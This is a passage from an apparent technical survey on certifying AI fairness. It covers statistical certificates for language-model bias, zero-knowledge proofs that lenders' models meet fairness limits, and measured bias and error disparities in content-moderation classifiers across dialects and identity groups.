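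The table also shows how much a certificate depends on where the prompts come from. Mistral-7B looks nearly unbiased with random prefixes and badly biased with jailbreaks, and neither column describes ordinary use. A certificate based on a realistic mix of prompts can still miss a serious problem. If one prompt in a thousand concerns a loan and the model's answers to those are always biased, the overall rate is only 0.1%, and 50 random trials will miss the bias 95% of the time.

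#### Errors by the judge

The detector for these gender prompts agreed with people in only 76% of cases. If a detector misses a quarter of biased answers, 50 trials with no detected bias allow a true rate of up to about 7.8%, rather than 5.8%. A detector can also flag unbiased answers, which makes a model look worse than it is. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a statistical method for certifying models with imperfect judges, but it relies on human labels, and any bias in those labels carries over into the certificate.

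Chaudhary and colleagues counted refusals as unbiased, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect result. Several of the better results came partly from refusals.

Another difficulty is that two answers may differ for reasons unrelated to identity. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that tests which swap identity words tacitly assume that identity caused the difference. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a tester should also measure how much the answers differ when the prompt stays the same.

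#### Writing down what the certificate covers

A sampling certificate is valid only if the prompts are independent draws from a stated distribution, and an improvised script can easily get this wrong. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for computing such certificates. The user describes possible prompts as a graph of linked pieces of text, and the program samples from the graph, queries the model, passes the answers to a judge and calculates the bounds. A lender might use it to draw random incomes, debts and names for loan applications. An auditor could then read the program to see which applications the certificate covers.

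The paper shows how to write the earlier bias test as a short program but reports no new results on bias. Its new tests cover driving and privacy. In one driving test, a model that interprets images gave incorrect or unsafe answers at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

#### A guarantee for each word

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, change how a model writes instead of only testing it. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) twice, once from the original prompt and once from a copy with the identity words masked. The method blends the two sets of scores:

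$$\hat{z} = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

If "nurse" scores 3 with the original prompt and 1 with the masked one, and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the blended score is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The model then normally picks only from tokens that are likely enough under both the blended and masked predictions.

On standard tests, the method reduced measured bias by 30–55% with almost no loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks. Its guarantee, however, only limits how often it wrongly excludes a token. With the setting that Fayyazi and colleagues chose, the permitted set includes the true next token at least 90% of the time, on average over contexts like those used for calibration. This puts no limit on bias, since the true next token in human writing may itself be a stereotype. The guarantee also weakens over a whole answer. If each step can fail 10% of the time, the simplest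 upper bound on the chance of a failure within ten steps is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Fayyazi and colleagues warn users not to mistake the guarantee for total immunity from bias.

### Which comments people would treat alike

All these methods need a rule for which texts deserve the same treatment, and most use a list of interchangeable words. To test such rules, Dorner and colleagues rewrote online comments that mentioned one group so that they mentioned another, using word lists, a model trained to change the group, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. US crowdworkers then judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one comment in a pair.

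Nine workers judged each of 720 pairs of texts that swapped men and women, Christians and Muslims, or Black and white people. The majority wanted both texts treated equally in 94% to 98% of pairs, depending on how the researchers had made the pairs. Simple swaps like these therefore seem a reasonable basis for a certificate.

Dorner and colleagues also drew 500 pairs at random from a larger pool, which included swaps between different kinds of group. A majority of workers favoured equal treatment in only 78.8% of these pairs. One rewrite changed "boys" to "Hindus" in a remark about people not going fishing on their holidays. Workers often did not want equal treatment for pairs like this, because the new version can read as mockery. Some other pairs failed for simpler reasons, such as GPT-3 producing an unrelated sentence.

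Automatic rewriting also produced false or meaningless text. One swap changed "white house" to "black house", and another described Barack Obama as white.

If a certificate required the same verdict for both comments in every pair in the pool, about a fifth of its requirements would go against the majority's view. A model could meet those only by deleting some harmless comments or keeping some abusive ones. Workers could also give one-way judgements, for example that a moderator who deletes the first comment must also delete the second, but not the reverse. A rule that always requires identical verdicts can't express these judgements.

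A majority vote also hides disagreement. Across the 500 pairs, only 70.9% of individual answers favoured equal treatment. Dorner and colleagues caution against using their labels directly in high-stakes moderation, partly because the workers all lived in the US and were not experts in hate speech or discrimination law. They suggest that in some settings it may be better to require equal treatment whenever even one person thinks it is necessary.

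They also tried to learn the rule from about 5,500 labelled pairs. The best version had a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing, and identified fewer than half of the pairs that people thought a moderator could treat differently. A certificate based on this rule would inherit those errors.

Word lists also miss pairs that deserve equal treatment. Dorner and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier to give the same result when a comment's identity word was swapped for another from a list of 50. It did so for 98.3% of new pairs made from the same list, but for only 86.3% of pairs from the model trained to change the group. Training on the full range of pairs worked better. It raised the share of matching results from 82.1% to 96.5% on pairs that people had judged to deserve equal treatment, but balanced accuracy at detecting toxicity fell from 88.2% to 85.9%.

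## Proving fairness without revealing the model

Checking a fairness certificate often requires the model's weights, which lenders keep secret from competitors and the public. Without them, an applicant or regulator has to trust that the lender calculated the certificate correctly and uses the certified model for real decisions. Two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, let outsiders check both claims without seeing the weights.

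### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment binds a lender to a model without revealing it. The lender combines the model's weights with a long random number and runs them through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. The lender then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender can't later find different weights that produce the same one. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the secret were just a cutoff between 0.01 and 0.99, an outsider could compute all 99 possible strings and see which one matched.

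A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls are different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

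A lender keeps its model's weights secret while proving a statement about the committed model, such as that its approval rates for two groups differ by less than five percentage points on a certain dataset. Many systems turn this calculation into polynomials and test them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if the checker picks from $2^{64}$ possible points, a false claim passes less than once in $10^{17}$ attempts. The checker doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation, but the lender does far more work than it would to run the model normally.

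### Five systems compared

The systems prove different things. *Confidential-PROFITT* (2023) covers the training of decision trees. FairProof (Yadav and colleagues) gives each applicant an individual certificate. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves a related property for much larger networks. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) compares approval rates between groups and continues checking once the model is in use. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a fairness score from the model's weights.

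| System | What the lender proves | Data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | A decision tree meets fairness limits set for its training | Training data | Under 2 minutes |
| FairProof | The size of one applicant's certificate | That applicant's details | 1.17 minutes and 43.5 KB on German Credit |
| PANDA | Everyone close to one case gets the same decision | That case's details | 4 to 6 minutes for 2.9 million parameters |
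| OATH | The gap in approval rates is below a public limit | A test set, then real applications | 0.23 seconds per applicant, plus about 83 minutes per audit |
| FairZK | A score that limits the gap between groups | Summary statistics | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters |

The times were measured on different computers and models, so they give only a rough idea of relative speed. All five systems save time by letting the lender do the hardest work outside the proof. The lender can search for an answer privately and then prove only that it is right, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

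Most of the systems reveal some information. FairZK and PANDA disclose the number and size of the network's layers, and OATH reveals to the auditor how many applicants came from each group.

### Fair training of decision trees

A decision tree sorts applicants by their answers to a series of questions, such as whether their income is above $40,000. Confidential-PROFITT limits how much each question can reveal about an applicant's group, measured by information gain. Suppose 100 people from each group reach a question. If 60 from group A and 40 from group B answer yes, the answer reveals about 0.03 bits, where one bit would identify the group with certainty. If 90 from group A and 10 from group B answer yes, it reveals 0.53 bits. A limit of 0.1 bits would allow the question in the first case but not in the second.

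The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a lender trained a model correctly is usually much harder than proving a single prediction, because training is long and often involves randomness. Confidential-PROFITT avoids most of that work. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), it proves that the finished decision tree is a valid and fair result for the training data, without proving every training step. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers a way to prove that XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees, was trained correctly, but it doesn't prove fairness.

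In experiments on four datasets, including one on credit card defaults, limiting the information gain made the finished trees fairer. But limiting each question doesn't directly limit the approval gap, and small amounts of information can add up. Ten questions that each reveal 0.03 bits could together reveal up to 0.3 bits. The proof also doesn't show which model handled a particular application. Franzese and colleagues point out that the lender would need a separate proof for each decision to show that it came from the certified tree.

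### A certificate for each applicant

With FairProof, the lender publishes a commitment to its model before it takes any applications. Each applicant then gets a decision, a certificate and a proof that both came from the committed model. The certificate states a distance, and anyone within that distance of the applicant would get the same decision, whatever their group. Since all applicants check their proofs against the same published commitment, they can be sure that the lender used the same model for everyone.

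To prove the certificate, the lender shows that its outward search through the network's regions started in the right region, moved only between neighbours, always took the nearest border next and stopped at a real decision boundary. Each border makes the proof take longer. The search covered an average of 13 borders per applicant for the network that took 1.17 minutes on German Credit, and 40 for another network with the same number of hidden units, which took 4.90 minutes. Applicants can check either proof in seconds, but the proof reveals how many borders the search covered.

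The method suits only small networks, and the largest one that Yadav and colleagues tested had ten hidden units. An applicant could also receive a valid proof that their certificate is close to zero. They might struggle to interpret any other value, because the distance combines income, debts and other inputs after rescaling.

PANDA avoids the search by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines and carrying those bounds through the network. This is much faster for large networks, but it can fail to prove a property that is true. The networks with 2.9 million parameters recognised handwritten digits. Zhong and colleagues ran only one test on a network from a fairness study, the ten-unit FairProof network for the Adult income data. They produced the proof in 35 seconds, about half FairProof's time.

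Two shortcuts make PANDA's results look slightly better than they are. The timings exclude the zero-knowledge layer, which Zhong and colleagues expect to increase the time by a small constant factor. The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, and the evidence that rounding rarely matters is only experimental.

### Checking real decisions

OATH has three stages:

1. The lender commits to a model and proves that the gap in approval rates on a test set is below a public limit.
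2. It answers applications almost as quickly as usual. The applicant signs the application, the lender signs the decision, and the applicant sends the auditor a commitment to both, which hides their contents.
3. Later, the lender proves that the gap across all these real decisions is below the limit. The auditor checks a random sample to confirm that the records are genuine and that the decisions came from the committed model.

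The sample can be fairly small. For false records to change the measured gap by $\varepsilon$, they must make up at least $\varepsilon/2$ of the records in one of the groups. A random sample of $\nu$ records from each group then misses all of them with a probability of at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 records from each group, a change of one percentage point would go undetected about five times in a billion, and a change of a quarter of a point about 0.9% of the time. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of applicants, so checking takes less work per application for a large lender.

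The 83-minute audit was for logistic regression. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per application if the lender receives a million applications, which comes to about 112 days of computing.

OATH has other limitations in lending. In the published version, the lender narrows the gap between groups by using a separate cutoff for each, which may count as disparate treatment. The proof also requires every applicant's group, which many lenders can only infer. OATH can check equalized odds, but this requires repayment outcomes, which lenders don't have for the people they refused.

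Its main advantage is that it covers the people who actually apply. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore call the result an "online fairness certificate" in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a later version of the paper. An applicant still gets no assurance at the moment of the decision, because the audit comes afterwards.

### A score from weights and summary data

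FairZK is fast because it doesn't prove any individual decisions. It uses summary data, which could come from a census. For each input $i$, it needs the difference $\delta_i$ between the two groups' averages and the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average, $\Delta_i$. For a logistic regression with weights $w_i$, the gap between the groups' average scores is at most

$$\frac{1}{4}\left|\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\right| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i$$

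Suppose a model gives income a weight of 2 and debts a weight of −1. The groups' averages differ by 0.5 on income and −0.2 on debts, and nobody is more than 3 from their group's average on either. The limit on the gap is then 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.8. But logistic regression scores are always between 0 and 1, so the gap already can't be more than 1.

The limits were above 1 in every experiment that Zhang, Dong and colleagues reported. The table shows their results for German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained three versions of each type of model, with different degrees of fairness.

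| Model | Measured approval gap | FairZK limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, version 1 | 10.2 points | 11.7 |
| Logistic regression, version 2 | 6.6 points | 10.6 |
| Logistic regression, version 3 | 2.1 points | 8.8 |
| Neural network, version 1 | 8.7 points | 2,022 |
| Neural network, version 2 | 4.9 points | 1,590 |
| Neural network, version 3 | 1.4 points | 301 |

A limit of 1 would correspond to a gap of 100 percentage points, so none of these limits rules out any gap. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest using the limit as a score to compare models of the same design, and fairer models did get lower scores. But the differences in score can be misleading. Two of their networks for the Adult income data had approval gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 points but scores of 57.0 and 54.8, so a regulator who saw only the scores would think the networks were about equally fair.

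FairZK shows that a lender can prove a calculation about a very large model in a few minutes, but the calculation isn't yet informative enough to certify a loan model as fair.

### The need for fresh test data

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that when a lender already knows the audit data, a valid proof about that data may not reflect how its model treats new applicants.

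The proposed remedy is for the lender to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test data. The auditor then draws a fresh sample that is independent of both the model and its training data, and the lender proves its results on that sample. The results still have the usual margins of error for the sample size, and applying them to later applicants still requires assuming that those applicants come from the same population.

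Once the lender has seen a sample, the auditor can't safely use it again for a later model. Public datasets such as German Credit are unsuitable for the same reason, even though researchers use them to test most of these systems. Collecting new applications for every audit is expensive, and an audit of equal opportunity also has to wait until borrowers repay or default.

OATH's last stage nearly meets the requirement without a separate sample, because the real applications arrive after the lender has committed to its model. FairProof doesn't need test data, since each certificate concerns the applicant who receives it. Confidential-PROFITT's proof of fair training depends on the lender's own training data, so an auditor would still want to test the finished tree on new applicants.

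### Use by lenders and regulators

The published experiments ran on researchers' own computers with benchmark data, and those for OATH and FairZK used ordinary laptops. They show that some of these proofs need only modest computing power, but not that any lender or regulator relies on them. In 2024, Franzese and colleagues considered all earlier systems of this kind unfit for real-world use. Two researchers who worked with Luck and colleagues are at J.P. Morgan AI Research, part of a large US bank, so at least one lender is studying the subject.

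Regulators may have less use for these proofs than applicants do, because US examiners can already inspect lenders. Applicants and fair-lending groups cannot, but they have little power to make a lender pay for a proof. Examinations drove most fair-lending testing, so lenders will probably not adopt these systems widely unless regulators ask for them.

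## Unequal errors in content moderation

Online platforms use models to help decide which posts people see. These models can make two kinds of error. A false positive flags a harmless post and may silence its author, and a false negative leaves abuse online for its targets to read. Either kind can affect some groups more than others.

### From a post to a decision

A platform starts with a written policy on what it bans, such as attacks on people because of their religion. People label example posts according to a policy, and the platform or an outside supplier trains a toxicity classifier on the labeled posts. The classifier scores each new post, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it picks.

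*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to act on a score. A site with few staff may delete everything above the threshold, while others send posts near the threshold to a human moderator. Platforms can also add a warning to a post, block it in some countries or stop recommending it. The post's author may be able to appeal.

Large language models now do some content moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes models that label training examples, summarise evidence for reviewers and draft explanations for the people who wrote the posts. Checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically use one only for posts that smaller classifiers can't classify reliably. A platform can put its policy in the model's prompt, where it is easy to change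 without retraining the model.

### Identity words as signals of abuse

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 0.03/0.005). The word alone therefore helped predict toxicity, and early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

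To measure the problem, the researchers put 51 identity terms into simple sentence templates, half of them toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, and those from the same template differed only in the identity term. False positive rates varied widely from term to term.

### Dialects that models and labellers misread

A classifier can also wrongly flag a post because of its author's dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Among tweets not labelled offensive, it classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It made the opposite error more often for white-aligned tweets, wrongly clearing 7.9% of them, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

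These rates treat the labels as correct, but the labels may be biased too. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the text said yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The figure was 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that a label depends on what the labeller knows about the author, but it can't establish which labels were right, because some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

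Labellers' attitudes matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites research in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

The problem persists. Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a widely used classifier scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. In August 2026, Kim, Choi and Kim's *Not Safe for All* tested the filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts from standard American English into each of five dialects. The table gives results for three filters.

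| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

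NSFW-T flagged nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in standard English, but only half as many in Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter missed slightly more harmful prompts in most dialects. LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts, which Kim and colleagues describe as over-flagging. That seems the wrong word, though its false positive rate for African American English also rose, from 3.8% to 8.1%.

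Unfamiliar spelling doesn't seem to explain the differences. When the researchers added enough random typos to shift a prompt's embedding as much as the dialect did, NSFW-T's false positive rate changed by less than half a percentage point.

The largest gap is also the least certain, because no native speakers checked the rewritten prompts. On one measure of similarity to their originals, the harmless prompts in Chicano English scored 0.61, compared with 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category. Some of the rewritten prompts may therefore have changed in meaning as well as dialect, although translating the prompts back into standard English showed only negligible differences.

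### Slurs that change meaning with the speaker

Some communities have reclaimed slurs that outsiders use against them, so the same word can express hatred or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how well language models distinguish the two uses. They used 300 posts from the dataset behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and a majority judged the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

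The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that is now being phased out. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the model and the community agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A model that labeled every post as reclaimed would be right 59% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly all were negative and the best was 0.04. The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers designed it for chatbot conversations rather than social media.

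Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma became better overall at identifying reclaimed posts. But its average score fell for derogatory posts too, so a platform that made this change would risk missing more abuse.

Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The labellers had to assume that the author belonged to the community, while the models' basic prompt only defined the task. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also much less capable than current ones.

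A platform could try to infer who is speaking. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) added a model that estimated whether an author was LGBTQ+, but their system did no better than a standard classifier on Italian and Spanish posts. Guessing people's sexuality would also seriously intrude on their privacy.

Slang without slurs can cause false positives too. On harmless examples of queer slang in *SLAyiNG* (2025), one classifier flagged 7.8% and another 31.2%.

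### Commercial moderation services

Many sites buy moderation from a large technology company. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five such services in 2024. The table shows the services' error rates on two datasets, each half abusive and half harmless. The first contains long comments with mostly explicit abuse, while the second contains many posts that rely on stereotypes and hints.

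| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: abuse missed | Implicit: harmless flagged | Implicit: abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services missed more implicit abuse than open insults, at least on the one dataset where Google had missed almost nothing. The good results on explicit abuse may overstate how well two of the services detect it. Jigsaw published both that dataset and Perspective API, and Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, suspected that Amazon had trained its service on the same comments.

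The errors differed between groups. On a dataset of partly machine-written statements, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. The services also tended to flag too many harmless posts about Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and often missed hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences and found that words for LGBTQ+ people raised the scores from every service, while words for Latino people often lowered them compared with "white". Both patterns could come from the training data. If a group rarely appears in the abusive training examples, the classifier doesn't learn to associate its name with abuse and misses more real abuse of that group.

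These error rates depend on the threshold for flagging a statement. On the partly machine-written statements, Perspective API flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones, even though its scores ranked toxic statements above harmless ones fairly well. A lower threshold would have caught more toxic statements, but most of the services gave customers little guidance on choosing one.

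The labels were also imperfect. When the researchers reread a sample of the apparent false positives, they judged between 2% and 13% to be hateful after all, depending on the service.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Whether a post stays up can depend on chance during training. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Among the 35 versions with similar accuracy, at least one disagreed with the others on 34% of texts. Among 16 versions of a second classifier, the figure was 24%.

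The comparison to judges who flip coins overstates the typical case. A text counts as disputed if even one of the 35 versions classifies it differently from the rest, so training more versions can only raise the share of disputed texts. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of all texts, or about 24% of the disputed ones. If a share $q$ of versions is in the minority on a typical disputed text, then $2q(1-q)$ is about 0.24 and $q$ is about 14%. The majority is then about six times as large as the minority, whereas coin flips would split the versions roughly evenly.

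In lending, having several equally accurate models lets a lender pick a fairer one. An author whose post is removed gets no such benefit, and can't tell from the deployed model alone that an equally accurate one would have kept the post. Certificates for toxicity classifiers don't help, because they cover changes to the text rather than a change of model.

The arbitrariness also differed between targeted groups. With the first classifier, versions conflicted on about 35% of texts aimed at LGBTQ+ people and 30% of those aimed at women or men. With the second, the rate for racist texts was more than double the rate for sexist ones. If the platform happens to use a version that misses abusive texts, the people targeted are harmed. The study grouped texts by target, so it doesn't measure whose harmless posts are wrongly removed most often.

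Ambiguous texts explain only part of the disagreement. Versions disagreed more often when human labellers did, but they also disagreed on texts that all the labellers had labelled the same way. The test datasets were deliberately difficult, so ordinary posts would probably cause fewer disagreements.

### Reducing the errors

#### More examples from neglected groups

Dixon and colleagues tried to weaken the link between identity words and abuse by adding harmless examples to the training data. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words and matched the passages' lengths to those of the comments, because short comments were more often toxic. After retraining, the total difference in false positive rates between identity terms fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. The retrained classifier ranked ordinary comments about as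 well as before.

This takes little work because nobody has to label the new passages. But it left most of the difference in place, and it requires a list of affected words, so it is little help with dialect.

Kim and colleagues retrained one filter on different mixtures of standard American English and dialect prompts. When they used only standard American English, the filter's false positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard American English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal shares of all six varieties removed the gap, and including even 1% dialect prompts nearly removed it.

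With balanced data, the filter was 99.95% accurate even for the group on which it did worst. This result is probably too optimistic for real posts, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources and the filter may have learned to recognise the source.

#### Reweighting and robust training

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, used real comments from news sites. He trained a small language model in three ways: with ordinary training, with reweighting by identity and label (much as a lender can reweight past loans), and with Group DRO, a robust method that keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the largest errors.

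Both alternatives improved the ranking of comments. With ordinary training, a toxic comment that mentioned no group outscored a harmless one about gay or lesbian people 80% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 92%, and robust training raised it to 90%. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 did not reliably improve. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error rate was for comments that mentioned each group than for those that mentioned none.

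| Group mentioned | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Black | 16.7 | 22.8 | 14.7 |
| Gay or lesbian | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| Muslim | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Christian | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Reweighting helped with comments about gay, Muslim and Christian people but widened the gaps for comments about Black and white people. Many of the false positives in the "white" group were remarks about racism, such as a comment that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people. Separate thresholds for each group hardly helped.

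Reweighting and robust training also made calibration worse. With ordinary training, scores were off by an average of 1 percentage point for comments that mentioned no group and about 9 points for comments about white or Black people. Reweighting raised the error for comments about white or Black people to about 26 points. Robust training made the groups more equal mainly by making the scores bad for all comments, with an average error of about 12 points even for those that mentioned no group.

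Both methods also led to some very confident mistakes, with between 1.5% and 4.3% of harmless comments about white, Muslim or gay people scoring above 0.99, compared with none under ordinary training. A site that automatically deletes the highest-scoring comments would remove them.

#### Referring uncertain posts to people

A platform can let the model classify clear cases and send the rest to moderators. With ordinary training, referring the least certain 30% of comments cut the error rate on the remainder from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments about Muslims and women, referring 20% nearly closed the gap with other comments.

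Referral helped much less with comments about white people. The error rate for these comments never fell below 14%, no matter how many the model referred, because it was confident in many of its mistakes. After robust training, referral raised the overall error rate because the model's confidence no longer indicated when it was right. Surana tested only one small model, and some groups had few comments (276 for white people and 129 for gay or lesbian people), so the exact figures are uncertain.

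Referring posts to human reviewers also works only if the reviewers judge better than the model. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, people who saw a tweet without information about its author or dialect were more likely to call African American English offensive than people who had that information. A moderator who sees only the text may repeat the classifier's mistake.

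## Why moderation needs different fairness tests from lending

Lenders and platforms both use a model's scores to make decisions, but the usual fairness tests rely on assumptions that fit lending better than moderation.

| | Lending | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | A person's chance of repaying | Whether a post breaks a rule |
| Who bears a wrongful refusal or removal | The applicant, and the lender that loses a customer | The speaker, and readers who miss the post |
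| Who bears a bad loan or missed abuse | The lender, and the borrower whose credit suffers | The people under attack, and other readers |
| Whether the truth comes out | Yes, for approved loans | People may still disagree after a review |
| Where identity appears | In the applicant's details and their proxies | In the author, the target and the words themselves |
| How fast the rules change | Slowly, since repayment keeps its meaning | Quickly, since a platform can rewrite its policy |
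| How people adapt | They improve or misstate their finances | They reword posts until these get through |
| What remedy follows | Reasons, a new application or a lawsuit | Reasons, an appeal and perhaps a restored post |

### Errors, truth and rules

An error in lending usually hurts both the lender and the applicant, whereas protecting one person in moderation often means removing another person's post. A fairness test for moderation therefore has to specify whether it compares groups of authors, targets or readers. A classifier could treat Black and white authors equally well and still miss more of the abuse aimed at Black people.

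Repayment data have gaps, but a lender and a borrower can normally agree on whether a payment arrived, while people who label abuse often disagree. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, and they agreed with one another a little less. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix.

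The classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic but 42% of those that women did. Those trained on women's ratings had almost the same gap, 47% against 43%. Both sets missed more of what women found toxic but cleared harmless comments about equally well by either standard. These figures don't seem to support Binns and colleagues' description of the gap as a tendency to flag comments that women found acceptable. The gap is small and may partly reflect the lower agreement among women, since inconsistent ratings are harder to predict.

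Binns and colleagues also note that research on loans and word embeddings mostly concerns characteristics protected by discrimination law. Moderation can harm the same groups, for instance by misreading a dialect, but many disputes are about viewpoints, such as whether a classifier flags liberal comments more often than conservative ones. People who share a viewpoint rarely form a well-defined group, and discrimination law doesn't specify how much weight each viewpoint deserves. Communities may also reasonably want different rules. The researchers conclude that no classifier can be neutral. Some errors are still not a matter of opinion, and few people would defend flagging a harmless statement because it mentions Jewish people.

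Platforms set most moderation rules. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. When a platform changes its terms, a classifier trained on older labels keeps applying the old rule.

### One threshold for every group

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook approached these problems. The paper separates three questions: whether the product is fair, whether its policy is fair, and whether the system applies the policy evenly. The team's test addresses the third question.

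Let $c$ be the cost of missing an abusive post relative to the cost of wrongly removing a harmless one. If a post has a probability $p$ of being abusive, removing it has an expected cost of $1-p$ and leaving it up has an expected cost of $cp$. Removal is the cheaper choice when $1-p \le cp$, or

$$p \ge t = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

In their spam example, a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed post, so $c$ is 0.1 and $t$ is 0.91. A lender that loses ten times as much on a default as on a wrongful refusal also has a $t$ of 0.91, but it needs that much confidence to approve a loan, whereas the platform needs that much to remove a post.

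The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, not on how much abuse a group posts. Bakalar and colleagues argue that two groups should have the same threshold if each kind of error is equally harmful for both.

#### The case against equal rates

They quickly reject equal removal rates, which would require a platform to remove the same share of posts from every group regardless of how much bullying each group does. Their argument against equal error rates is less obvious. Suppose groups X and Y each write 1,000 posts, and an accurate score sorts the posts into three kinds.

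| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a 95% chance of being abusive | 200 | 40 |
| Posts with a 60% chance of being abusive | 100 | 100 |
| Plainly harmless posts | 700 | 860 |
| Removed at a threshold of 0.91 | 200 | 40 |
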